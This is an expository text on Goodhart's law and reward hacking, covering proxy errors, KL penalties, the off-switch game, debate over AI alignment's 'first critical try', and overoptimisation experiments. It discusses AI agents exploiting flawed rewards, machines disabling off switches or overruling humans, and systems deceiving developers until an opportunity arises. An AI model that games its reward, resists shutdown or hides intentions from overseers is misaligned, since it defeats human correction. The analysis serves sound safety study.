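El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate the problem with a simulated recommendation algorithm. The user's tastes drift towards whatever the algorithm has already shown them, and the measure used to choose the algorithm's setting underestimates this drift. The researchers drew 100,000 settings and found a correlation of 0.8 between measured and actual satisfaction. The setting with the highest measured satisfaction scored 61,099, but its actual satisfaction was 986. The best available setting would have achieved 56,539. They do not regard such a simple example as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows how one wrong assumption about the user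 can make the highest-scoring setting a disastrous choice even when the measure is fairly accurate overall.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, programs that score a language model's text in place of human judgement. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous result. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because they measured the distribution of scores rather than errors, and random samples seldom include the extremes that optimisation is meant to find. They also used a search method to find high-scoring text, but could not search the whole space.

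If a score's errors were light-tailed and independent of the true value, optimising harder should keep improving the true result. But experiments have found that quality declines when systems optimise hard against a reward model. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors depend on the true value.

They describe a small example in which choosing by score fails even though the errors are light-tailed, because the errors depend on the true value. True values follow a standard normal distribution. The score is exact for any candidate whose true value is above 1 or below −1. Only the mediocre candidates in between have errors, with mean zero and standard deviation 2. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre candidates with large positive errors, so the winner's expected true value cannot exceed 1, however hard the system searches.

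### Best-of-n and KL divergence

The number of candidates is one measure of optimisation pressure. Another is the KL divergence, which measures how far a new distribution P has moved from an original distribution Q. It is the sum over all outcomes of P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x)), and it equals zero when P and Q are identical.

Best-of-n has a simple formula. Rank all possible actions by score, and let q be the fraction of the base distribution that scores lower than a given action. For a single random candidate, q is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its probability density is n × qⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 candidates must all score lower. Putting this density into the definition gives

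KL = ∫ n qⁿ⁻¹ log(n qⁿ⁻¹) dq = log n − (n − 1)/n,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The formula assumes that no two actions have the same score. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 1.4 for 10 candidates, 5.9 for 1,000 and 12.8 for a million.

This formula does not depend on the quality of the score. Choosing the best of 1,000 candidates gives a divergence of 5.9 whether the winner's average value is 2.3, as with the normal error above, or 0.4, as with the heavy-tailed one. The divergence measures how far a system has moved from ordinary behaviour, not whether the move was an improvement.

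Best-of-n limits the risk of a single choice. An action can be chosen only if it is among the n candidates, so whatever the score's errors, selection can make any kind of action at most n times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If one in a billion plans from the base distribution would be disastrous, the best of 1,000 is disastrous with probability at most one in a million. That figure depends on the base distribution being as safe as people think, and a one-in-a-billion frequency is hard to verify.

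A small KL divergence is a less reliable sign of a trustworthy score. A trained system might behave normally 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise take an action that scores one million but that the base distribution would produce only once in a billion. The divergence would be only about 0.013, far less than for the best of ten, yet the average score would rise by about 1,000. Kwa and colleagues prove that whenever scores in the base distribution are heavy-tailed, the average score can be arbitrarily high while the divergence is arbitrarily close to zero. This limits what developers can expect from KL penalties, which discourage a trained system from moving far from its original behaviour.

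If such a system runs only once, the average score matters less than the 1 in 1,000 chance that it takes the extreme action. Whether that chance is acceptable depends on what the action would destroy.

### Four types of Goodhart failure

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant proposed a widely used classification of these failures in 2018. It is less formal than the theorems but covers kinds of failure that a model of random errors can leave out.

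*Regressional* Goodhart is the optimiser's curse. For example, a student who gets the top mark in a large examination will probably get a slightly lower mark in the next one.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range no longer holds at the extremes. Two tablets of a painkiller may relieve more pain than one, but maximising the amount of the drug in the blood could kill the patient.

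In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. For example, a high barometer reading usually accompanies fine weather, but pushing the needle up by hand does not improve the weather.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone with their own aims knows which proxy will determine the choice and can exploit it. If a company chooses suppliers by their number of five-star reviews, a bad supplier can buy reviews.

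The four types differ in how much a person can learn about them before acting. Comparing past estimates with their results shows how large the regressional effect usually is, so people can correct for it in advance. The same records rarely contain the extremes that a strong optimiser would reach. A small trial that changes the proxy and watches the goal may reveal a causal mistake, if one is possible. Adversarial failures may be absent from old records, because nobody had a reason to manipulate the score before it mattered. A person with only one attempt may therefore have good data about the regressional effect, the mildest of the four, and have to rely on reasoning for the others.

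### Objectives that leave out something valuable

A score can also be wrong because it leaves something out, even if it measures everything else perfectly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a world with limited resources in which a person values several attributes, but an AI system pursues an objective that includes only some of them. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any such incomplete objective indefinitely drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low.

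For example, suppose a workshop has ten hours to divide between production and maintenance. The owner's utility is ln a + ln b, where a is the hours spent on production and b the hours spent on maintenance. The objective given to the system counts only production.

| Production hours | Maintenance hours | Owner's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |
| 9.999999 | 0.000001 | −11.51 |

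Every step down the table improves the objective, so the system has a reason to keep going. The last gains in production are tiny, but each requires a further cut in maintenance, and the owner's utility falls without limit as maintenance approaches zero. The objective doesn't make the system weigh the production gains against the owner's loss.

This result depends on the fixed total of ten hours. If the workshop had spare hours, the system could increase production without cutting maintenance, and leaving maintenance out of the objective would do no harm until the spare hours ran out. Any real objective leaves out many things that do not compete with it for resources.

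The loss also depends on the shape of the owner's utility function. If it were √a + √b, moving every hour to production would reduce utility from 4.47 to 3.16, a limited loss. The loss can be unlimited only if running out of an omitted attribute is disastrous, as running out of air is for a person in a sealed room. The system must also carry the optimisation far enough. Under the original utility function, stopping at six hours of production would lower the owner's utility by only 0.04.

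Real cases may lack any of these features. Actual losses are bounded, even when they are as large as a death or the end of a company. A system may preserve things its objective omits, because the plans it considers come from people or from a model trained on human behaviour. The theorem describes what happens in the limit of optimisation, and most systems stop well before that.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that results in their model can improve if the objective refers to the full state of the world instead of a few attributes, or if the person can update the objective over time. In the workshop, an owner who checked after each hour moved would see the 6–4 split, notice the neglected machines and add maintenance to the objective.

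This second repair works only if the change is gradual. If the system commits to a 9.99–0.01 split in a single irreversible action, the owner can't notice anything partway through. That leaves the first repair, which requires an objective that covers everything relevant before the system acts. Yudkowsky's burning-building story is about how long such an objective might have to be.

Wang and colleagues propose a related hypothesis about language models. They describe training scores as compressed versions of complicated human goals, in which very different outputs can receive the same score. For instance, a flawed scoring program may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. They do not offer a proof comparable to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's.

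### Proxies that can never mislead

Since omissions and errors can do so much harm, it would be useful to have a proxy that is simpler than the true goal but never misleading. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse et al. (2022) call a proxy "unhackable" if increasing its expected value can never decrease the expected true reward. A proxy is hackable if, for some pair of policies (rules for choosing actions), one policy does better on the proxy and the other does better on the true reward.

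This condition is extremely hard to meet when policies can involve chance. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for the set of all stochastic policies, which choose actions with any probabilities, a proxy and a true reward can be unhackable only in trivial cases. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem with two exceptions. Either one of the rewards is trivial, meaning that it treats all policies as equally good, or the two rewards are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order. The theorem also covers smaller sets of policies that contain an open set, which roughly means that some policy in the set can be varied slightly in every direction without leaving the set.

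A choice between three actions shows why a proxy can get every action in the right order and still fail.

| Action | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 |

Both columns rank C above B and B above A. A lottery with a 60% chance of C and a 40% chance of A has an expected proxy score of 1.8 and an expected true reward of 1.2. Switching from this lottery to B raises the proxy score to 2 but lowers the true reward to 1, so the proxy is hackable.

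This happens because expected rewards are linear. Each is a sum of the rewards for individual actions, weighted by how often the policy takes them. Small changes in these weights can move a policy in any direction, so unless the two rewards increase in exactly the same direction, some change will raise one and lower the other.

If the system must choose one of the three actions without randomizing, the proxy in this example is unhackable. Skalse and colleagues show that non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist for deterministic policies, which involve no chance, and for finite sets of stochastic policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a corrected version of the result for finite sets, which requires that the policies' action frequencies do not all lie on one line.

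The exception matters for one-shot objectives because a person may be choosing from a short list of fixed plans. However, it guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, and finding that proxy could require already knowing the true reward. The same paper studies systems that rely on an imperfect model of the world. It reaches a similar impossibility result for exploitation of the model's errors, but finds no matching guarantee for finite sets. A person with a short list of plans and a reasonable objective could still be misled by a wrong forecast.

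The definition may also be stricter than necessary. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks any pair of policies in the wrong order, including pairs that no system would choose between. In the table, an optimiser would pick C under either reward and do no harm. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls unhackability clearly too restrictive as a definition of a reasonable proxy. For a one-shot decision, the most important comparison may be between the proposed plan and leaving things as they are. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) similarly compares only an optimised policy with a reference policy, and proves that its repaired reward is not hackable relative to those two.

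*Correlated Proxies* instead requires only that the proxy and the true reward be correlated in the situations that a reference policy produces. Reward hacking then means that optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy achieves. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee from this assumption. Measured in standard deviations of the true reward, the gain over the reference policy is at least

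r × s − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − s²).

Here r is the correlation, s is the new policy's average proxy score in standard deviations, and χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the reference. The first term is the improvement expected from the correlation, and the second allows for the worst error compatible with that correlation.

For best-of-n, χ² equals n²/(2n − 1) − 1. In the model from the beginning of this section, where the scores are normal and r is 0.71, choosing the best of 10 guarantees a gain of about 0.1 standard deviations. At 13 candidates the guaranteed gain is negative. The bound allows a loss of 2.9 standard deviations at 100 candidates and 13 at 1,000. If the errors are independent and normal, the actual gain at 1,000 would be 2.3, so the bound is very pessimistic in that case. But someone who knows only the correlation can't be sure that the errors meet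 those conditions.

The bound also applies only to policies that stick to actions the reference policy sometimes takes. Liu and colleagues note that the correlation places no constraint on actions the reference policy never takes, so the true reward for those actions could be arbitrarily bad.

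## Arguments about acting without a second attempt

A person who suspects that a score is wrong can wait for more information or try something smaller before acting on it. Decision theory offers a way to work out what the delay is worth.

### What irreversibility costs

The main idea comes from an economics paper, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), which considers whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will come to value it. An owner who leaves the land alone can still build on it after learning that few people care about it, but an owner who has already built can't act on the news that many people did. This gives preservation extra value, even for someone who doesn't mind risk and cares only about the average result.

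The OECD calls this extra value "quasi-option value" and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It credits the idea to Arrow and Fisher and to Claude Henry, who also published on it in 1974. Delay has this value only if there is uncertainty, the action is irreversible, and waiting offers a chance to learn.

Suppose an objective has a 95% chance of being right. Carrying it out gains 10 if it is right and loses 100 if it is wrong, for an average gain of 4.5. If someone could undo a mistake and limit the total loss to 10, the average gain would be 9, so irreversibility halves the value of acting.

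Now suppose the person can first run a reversible trial that lowers the payoff by 1 and reveals 80% of errors. If it reveals an error, the person abandons the objective and gets 0. The trial reduces the chance of acting on a wrong objective from 5% to 1%.

| Course of action | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Commit at once | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 | 4.5 |
| Trial that reveals 80% of errors | 0.95 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 − 1 | 7.5 |
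| Trial when errors appear only at full scale | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 − 1 | 3.5 |

The quasi-option value, which is the value of learning from the trial, is 4, the difference between the last two rows. After the cost of the trial, the net gain over committing at once is 3. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) makes the same distinction. Quasi-option value is the value of learning given that the person waits, while the Dixit–Pindyck option value is the net value of waiting.

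In practice, people often don't know whether errors will show up before full scale. If the trial works as described with probability p and otherwise reveals nothing, its value is 3.5 + 4p, so p only needs to be above 25% for the trial to be worth running. But this calculation assumes no false alarms. A trial that wrongly rejected a third of correct objectives would be slightly worse than no trial.

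An uninformative trial can also lead to losses far larger than the resources it uses. Suppose the possible loss is 300 instead of 100. Committing is then worth −5.5, and a sensible person refuses. After a clean trial, someone who thinks it reveals 80% of errors will put the chance of a wrong objective at about 1% and the value of committing at 6.8, so they will go ahead. If errors appear only at full scale, the chance is still 5%, and because of the trial they have taken a bet they would otherwise have refused.

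Waiting can be irreversible too. In Yudkowsky's burning building example, the relative outside can't spend a week running trials, because the mother may also die if the relative does nothing. If abandoning the objective is as bad as getting it wrong, discovering an error helps only when there is still time to correct it.

### Whether anyone can intervene in time

Some actions take long enough that a person can stop them partway. This works only if

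time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the action is complete.

If the damage becomes irreversible before the action is complete, that earlier moment is the deadline for stopping the action. The time needed to stop it also includes any delay before the stop takes effect.

Shortening only one of the three times may not prevent the harm. A program might take 40 seconds to delete a company's only copy of its records. An alert appears after 10 seconds, an engineer needs a minute to understand it, and the stop command takes 5 seconds. Even if the stop command worked instantly, it would come 30 seconds after the records were gone. In Wiener's factory example, by contrast, only the noticing was slow.

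The deadline is hardest to meet when the harm is self-reinforcing. Yudkowsky and Soares use nuclear reactors as an example in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, describes their concern that nuclear reactions can escalate faster than people can respond. If a harm doubles every ten minutes and becomes irreversible at 100 units, an alarm at 1 unit leaves about 66 minutes to respond. An alarm ten times as sensitive adds only about 33 minutes. If the harm doubles every ten seconds, the first alarm leaves about 66 seconds.

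All of these times vary from one occasion to the next, so a response that is fast enough on average may still be too slow on the only occasion that matters. Experiments have measured how well people respond in time, but a designer can also have the system propose its action and wait for permission, so that the time limit starts only after somebody has approved the action. That raises the question of why a machine built to pursue an objective would wait.

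### The off-switch game

A machine doesn't need an instinct for survival to resist being switched off, because it can't achieve most objectives once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study when a machine would nevertheless leave its off switch alone. In their model, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. The robot's goal is to maximise that value, but it is unsure what U is. It has three options:

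- It can bypass the human and act, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

Suppose the human is rational, meaning that they allow the action exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting then yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. For every possible U, this is at least as good as acting and at least as good as switching off, so it is also at least as good on average. The robot's gain from waiting is

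Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that U might be positive and might be negative.

In the earlier example, where U is 10 with probability 0.95 and −100 with probability 0.05, acting is worth 4.5 and waiting is worth 9.5. The robot gains 5 by waiting because the human blocks the harmful case. The human's decision therefore reveals every error, as a trial would, but without causing the harm.

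The gain from waiting depends on the human's choice carrying information about U. If the switch were triggered at random, the expected value of waiting would be a weighted average of the values of acting and switching off, so it could never exceed the better of the two.

The case for waiting also depends on the robot's uncertainty. A robot that is certain its action has utility U = 10 learns nothing from the human, so waiting can't improve the result, and any chance that the human will switch it off by mistake makes waiting worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is optimal for a certain robot only if the human is perfectly rational.

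Most real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose the human is equally likely to choose wrongly whether the action is good or bad. The next table shows how often the human can be wrong before the robot does better by ignoring them.

| Robot's probability that the action loses 100 | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Human error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
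| 5% | 4.5 | 9.5 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 9.89 | 9.99 | 1% |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

An unsure robot should defer even to a rather unreliable human, while a nearly certain one should overrule even a very reliable human. Overruling the human is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to offer the child an off switch.

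A robot with misplaced confidence can act when it should have waited. If it puts the chance of harm at 0.1% when it is really 5%, it will overrule a human who errs 10% of the time. At the true 5%, waiting is worth 8.05 and acting is worth 4.5. The designer therefore has to specify the robot's uncertainty correctly as well as its goal, and a robot with only one attempt can't learn from the result that it was overconfident.

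Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model of human error, in which the human allows the action with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)). A larger β means a less rational human. If the robot's belief about U is normal with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C),

where π′ is how quickly the chance of permission rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if overrides were random. The first is what it gains because the human is more likely to permit good actions than bad ones.

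A human who follows this formula makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. That assumption is optimistic for one-shot objectives, because approving a disastrous plan that looks excellent is a high-stakes mistake, which would be rare under the formula.

A designer can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because such a robot would keep asking and would be poor at picking out an action worth proposing. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes a robot less valuable, and that the loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same need for a fine balance.

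Private information also weakens the result. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the human and the machine different views of the situation and proves that the machine may then have a reason to disable the switch even if the human is perfectly rational. For example, a machine that has seen a reassuring test result may expect a human who hasn't seen it to block a good action.

In the original game, the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, gather information from them and then decide for itself. The game also assumes that the robot wants what is good for the human, which training may fail to produce. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes an alternative by Nayebi that ranks the machine's goals in strict order of priority instead of relying on uncertainty about preferences. This approach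 provably meets formal criteria for accepting correction.

The most important assumption for one-shot objectives is that the human knows whether U is positive before anything happens. Waiting gives the person as long as they need to decide, but it doesn't help them recognise a bad plan whose faults become visible only when someone carries it out.

### The claim that there is only one critical attempt

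Yudkowsky applies this worry to the whole project of building AI systems more capable than people. In his essay "AGI Ruin" (2022), he argues that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time anyone operates a system capable enough to kill everybody if it is misaligned. He writes that people can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but not from an error that kills everyone.

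He thinks people could work out alignment in a hundred years if they could retry without limit, as scientists usually can, and that most of the danger comes from having to succeed the first time. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* repeats the argument. In a review, Adler quotes the book's description of the central difficulty as the gap between "before and after". In the "before" period, an AI system can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals.

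Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts Yudkowsky's claim that there is only one critical try but rejects the claim that people can't learn from experiments and failures before it, and he accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the two. He argues that researchers can, for example, build toy models of alignment failures and test whether they can interpret what a system is doing. He thinks they can even study deception in advance, in which a system behaves well in order to mislead its developers.

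Christiano still thinks there is a good chance that AI systems will irreversibly disempower humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. People usually solve technical problems because failures force them to, but he expects companies to be able to build valuable products without solving alignment. In his view, this lack of pressure makes the institutional problem much harder and the scientific problem only somewhat harder.

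Yudkowsky's essay allows for learning from weaker systems, so the disagreement is about how much of that learning will carry over to more powerful ones. Even a lot of learning might be too little. Suppose a design has ten serious faults, any of which would be fatal at full power, and a round of testing on weaker systems finds each one independently with probability 80%. The chance of finding all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If later rounds are equally good and independent of the first, the chance rises to 66% after two rounds and 92% after three. But if one of the faults can't appear in a weaker system, more rounds of testing won't find it.

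Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect faults of that kind. A more intelligent system has options that a weaker one lacks, so a problem may first appear, or reappear after a patch, at a higher level of ability. For example, a system might become able to overpower its developers only once it is already dangerous. He also roughly estimates that if deceiving developers is typical of alignment problems in how early it appears, about half of all such problems will appear after it.

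Christiano finds this last argument misleading. Developers won't live to see the later problems unless they solve deception, and once they solve it, they can go on to study the rest. He also doubts that conditions will change drastically. Developers train systems continuously as the systems' abilities grow, and he foresees nothing that would require them to carry alignment across a big leap from low intelligence to high.

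Two reviews of the book make the same point. In *More Was Possible* (2025), Collier quotes the book's statement that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test" and argues that it depends on the unstated assumption that current systems are too different from a superintelligence to teach anyone anything about it. She thinks people will have more than one shot if progress is continuous, even if it is fast. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on a sudden jump in ability, but she disagrees.

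Kraus discusses Yudkowsky and Soares's online rejoinder that any AI system people can safely test is "operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everybody. They compare relying on earlier alignment techniques to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars after testing it only on Earth. Kraus replies that they don't make clear why there should be such a clean break between systems that are safe to study and the first ones that are too dangerous. Without a break, each generation of systems could help make the next one safe.

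Continuous progress helps less than Collier and Kraus suggest, because a smooth increase in ability can still abruptly change what a system can do. A bank clerk's spending limit might rise slightly every month, but only one of those increases makes it possible to empty a particular account. A clerk waiting for that opportunity would look honest in every earlier audit. Continuity does make last month's audits informative about most other kinds of error, and an auditor who foresees the danger can stage a false opportunity in advance, although this works only if the clerk can't tell that it is false.

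The two sides also differ over whether AI systems can do some of the safety research. Christiano expects them to speed up alignment work considerably before they become catastrophically dangerous, and he points out that checking a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every field of research. According to Kraus, the book answers that a system able to discover alignment techniques on its own would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell right solutions from wrong ones. The off-switch game, by contrast, assumes that a person can evaluate a proposal before acting on it.

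Nobody has settled how many faults show up before the critical try, so the existence of such a try doesn't justify confidence in either survival or doom. It does imply that weaker tests should be judged by which faults they could have revealed. The same is true of smaller one-shot objectives. For example, a company that tests a pump controller at low pressure learns about wiring and software errors but may learn nothing about a seal that fails only at high pressure.

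### Whether an unknown breaking point requires a limit

If developers can't test a proxy under the conditions that matter, they might decide to optimise it less. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that general-purpose AI needs such a limit as a matter of principle. Their argument has four main steps:

1. Training never produces a system that perfectly satisfies its objective, because models, data and computing power are all finite.
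2. The objective is itself only a proxy, because nobody can write down everything that people want as a mathematical function.
3. Under strong optimisation, the gap between proxy and goal can make further optimisation useless or harmful, depending mainly on whether the gap or the goal has the heavier tail.
4. Since nobody can write down the goal, nobody can know those tails or locate the breaking point beforehand.

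They conclude that continued optimisation is likely to cross the breaking point eventually. For increasingly autonomous systems, they expect this to lead to an irreversible loss of control, because resisting correction helps a system achieve almost any goal. They suggest stopping the optimisation early, with a safety margin, or limiting the model's capacity so that it can't be optimised further.

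The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third relies on results about particular families of distributions, as Maier and colleagues acknowledge. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples include cases where strong selection works well.

The fourth step is partly right. People can judge individual outcomes without a formula for what they value, so they can gather some evidence about the gap, but little about its far tail. For an unrepeatable action, that limit supports the claim that the exact breaking point is unknowable in advance.

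Maier and colleagues go further and call the harmful case a plausible default, because the gap can grow in any of the many directions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. But having many directions doesn't by itself produce a heavy tail, since the sum of any fixed number of light-tailed errors is also light-tailed. They also argue that without a mathematical description, these gaps are indistinguishable from the ones that cause disaster, but by the same reasoning they are indistinguishable from harmless ones. Ignorance is a good reason to take the harmful case seriously, but it can't show that the harmful case is usual.

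The call for a limit can survive without that claim. Suppose each doubling of the number of candidates adds 1 to the result until the proxy breaks, and the break is equally likely to come at any of the next 20 doublings. Anyone who searches past the break gets a loss of L instead of the gains. A person who must choose the number of doublings, k, in advance can expect

k × (1 − k/20) − L × k/20.

If L is 10, the best choice is 5 doublings. If L is 20 or more, any extra search is worse than none. A person who could check the result after each doubling wouldn't need a limit, because they could continue until the proxy broke and then undo the last doubling. Without a second attempt, a limit is necessary, and it makes sense even though nobody knows where the proxy will break.

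The right limit in this example depends on the stakes and on a guess about where the break might be. The example therefore doesn't support one fixed limit for every use of a general-purpose system, since a limit strict enough for an irreversible action would make the system much less useful for work that people can check and redo. The proposed safety margin is also hard to set, because nobody can measure a distance from a point they can't locate. People would have to measure it from something known, such as the hardest search whose results they have already examined.

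The two suggested methods also apply to training, so they wouldn't limit a best-of-n search that a finished system carries out before it acts.

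## Experiments that optimise harder against a fixed proxy

Finding where a proxy fails requires measuring the intended goal separately. In a laboratory, researchers can choose the goal themselves, give the system only a proxy for it, and record the system's scores on both as it optimises harder.

### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) designed the standard version of this experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. AI companies often improve a language model by asking people which of two answers they prefer, training a reward model to predict those choices, and optimising the language model against the reward model. Gao and colleagues would have needed many human judgements to measure the effect of optimisation precisely, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the intended goal.

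The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The researchers labelled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred in each of 100,000 pairs. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

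As optimisation increased, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gain in gold score is

- d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n, and
- d × (α − β × log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α is roughly how fast optimisation improves the result at first, and β is how strongly the proxy's flaws then reduce it. The constants differ between the two methods.

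Under the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. If the peak came at 400 candidates, where the divergence is about 5, the gain would fall to zero at a divergence of 20, which would take over a billion candidates. Best-of-n therefore leaves a wide margin for error in this setting. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the original model, because each training step starts from the result of the last one.

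The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and its prediction held up when they tested it with up to 60,000. This is good evidence that the curve continues smoothly, although the extra candidates only raised the divergence from about 6 to about 10.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the decline was weaker. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, whatever their size. Using four times as many comparisons improved the results substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons had no effect.

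A KL penalty during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Independent, normally distributed errors could not have made the gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were better in the proxy's training data, the proxy might learn to favour length, and optimisation would then produce answers far longer than any in that data. Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to be able to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they caution that the formulas may not hold for models that can.

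They also estimate the value of a second attempt. Suppose developers split the optimisation into k equal rounds, collecting fresh comparisons and training a new proxy for each. If α and β stay constant and the distances add up, the final gain under reinforcement learning increases by β × d × log k, where d is the total distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round gives at most 1.36, while four rounds covering the same total distance give 3.24. A one-shot objective allows only one round, so this increase is zero.

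### More capable agents and sudden drops

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied the agent's ability instead of the proxy's quality. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulations: highway traffic, a pandemic response, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They made the agents more capable mainly by enlarging the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, but also tried longer training, finer control and more accurate observations.

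For five of the nine proxies, more capable agents achieved a lower true reward. In four of those five, the drop was sudden because the agents switched to a different strategy at a certain size.

In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled some of the cars joining a highway from a ramp. The goal was to shorten the average commute, and the proxy was average speed. Small agents merged these cars, which slowed the others a little, but larger agents stopped them on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the cars already on the highway greatly outnumbered those waiting. The average commute became much longer, because the people on the ramp never reached their destinations.

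The insulin example is less convincing. Pan and colleagues used the risk to the patient's health as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true reward. Larger agents reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but the extra insulin cost more than the hospital visits it prevented. This counts as a failure only if the patient cares more about cost than health, and many patients would put their health first.

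Riverraid shows that a wrong proxy can be harmless. The proxy rewarded a plane for surviving and for not shooting, while the true reward was the game's score. Larger agents flew better and survived longer, so they also passed more checkpoints and scored more points. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.

Most of the proxies that failed correlated positively with the true reward. The exception was the highway proxy, average speed, which correlated negatively, so a careful designer might have noticed the problem in ordinary data. Proxies with a very high correlation produced no reward hacking.

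Pan and colleagues also tested whether detector programs could recognise a harmful agent without seeing the true reward. Each detector measured how much an agent's choices differed from those of a smaller agent that people had already checked. Given one harmful and one acceptable agent, a perfect detector would always rate the harmful one as more suspicious, and guessing would succeed half the time. The detectors succeeded between 45% and 89% of the time, and each scored below 60% on at least one task. Someone with a single attempt wouldn't know which detector suited the task.

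Gao and colleagues found that the size of the optimising model mattered much less. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its best gold score at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. They compared only two sizes, so they could have missed a threshold. The difference may also arise because their language models had already learned to imitate human answers, which optimisation then shifted gradually. A larger driving agent, by contrast, may be able to learn a strategy that a smaller one can't.

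### Later work on the language-model curve

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a model in which true rewards follow a normal distribution. If a system learns from M comparisons and stays within a KL divergence of K, its expected gain is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

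where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the comparisons contain too little information to support any further gain, whatever method the system uses. If every response is relevant, the limit is 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37%.

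The researchers tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of between 0.6 and 4 billion. They generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached for each amount of training data, M. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, and did slightly better when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the preferences. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the gains grow very slowly than it is for the exact formula.

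The theory may make excessive optimisation look safer than it is. In the model, a response that appears in none of the comparisons is average in expectation, so searching too far wastes effort but doesn't produce worse results than usual. But a real proxy can give its highest score to something unfamiliar and harmful. Aouad and colleagues also have not yet tested their formula with human preferences or with a language model trained against the proxy.

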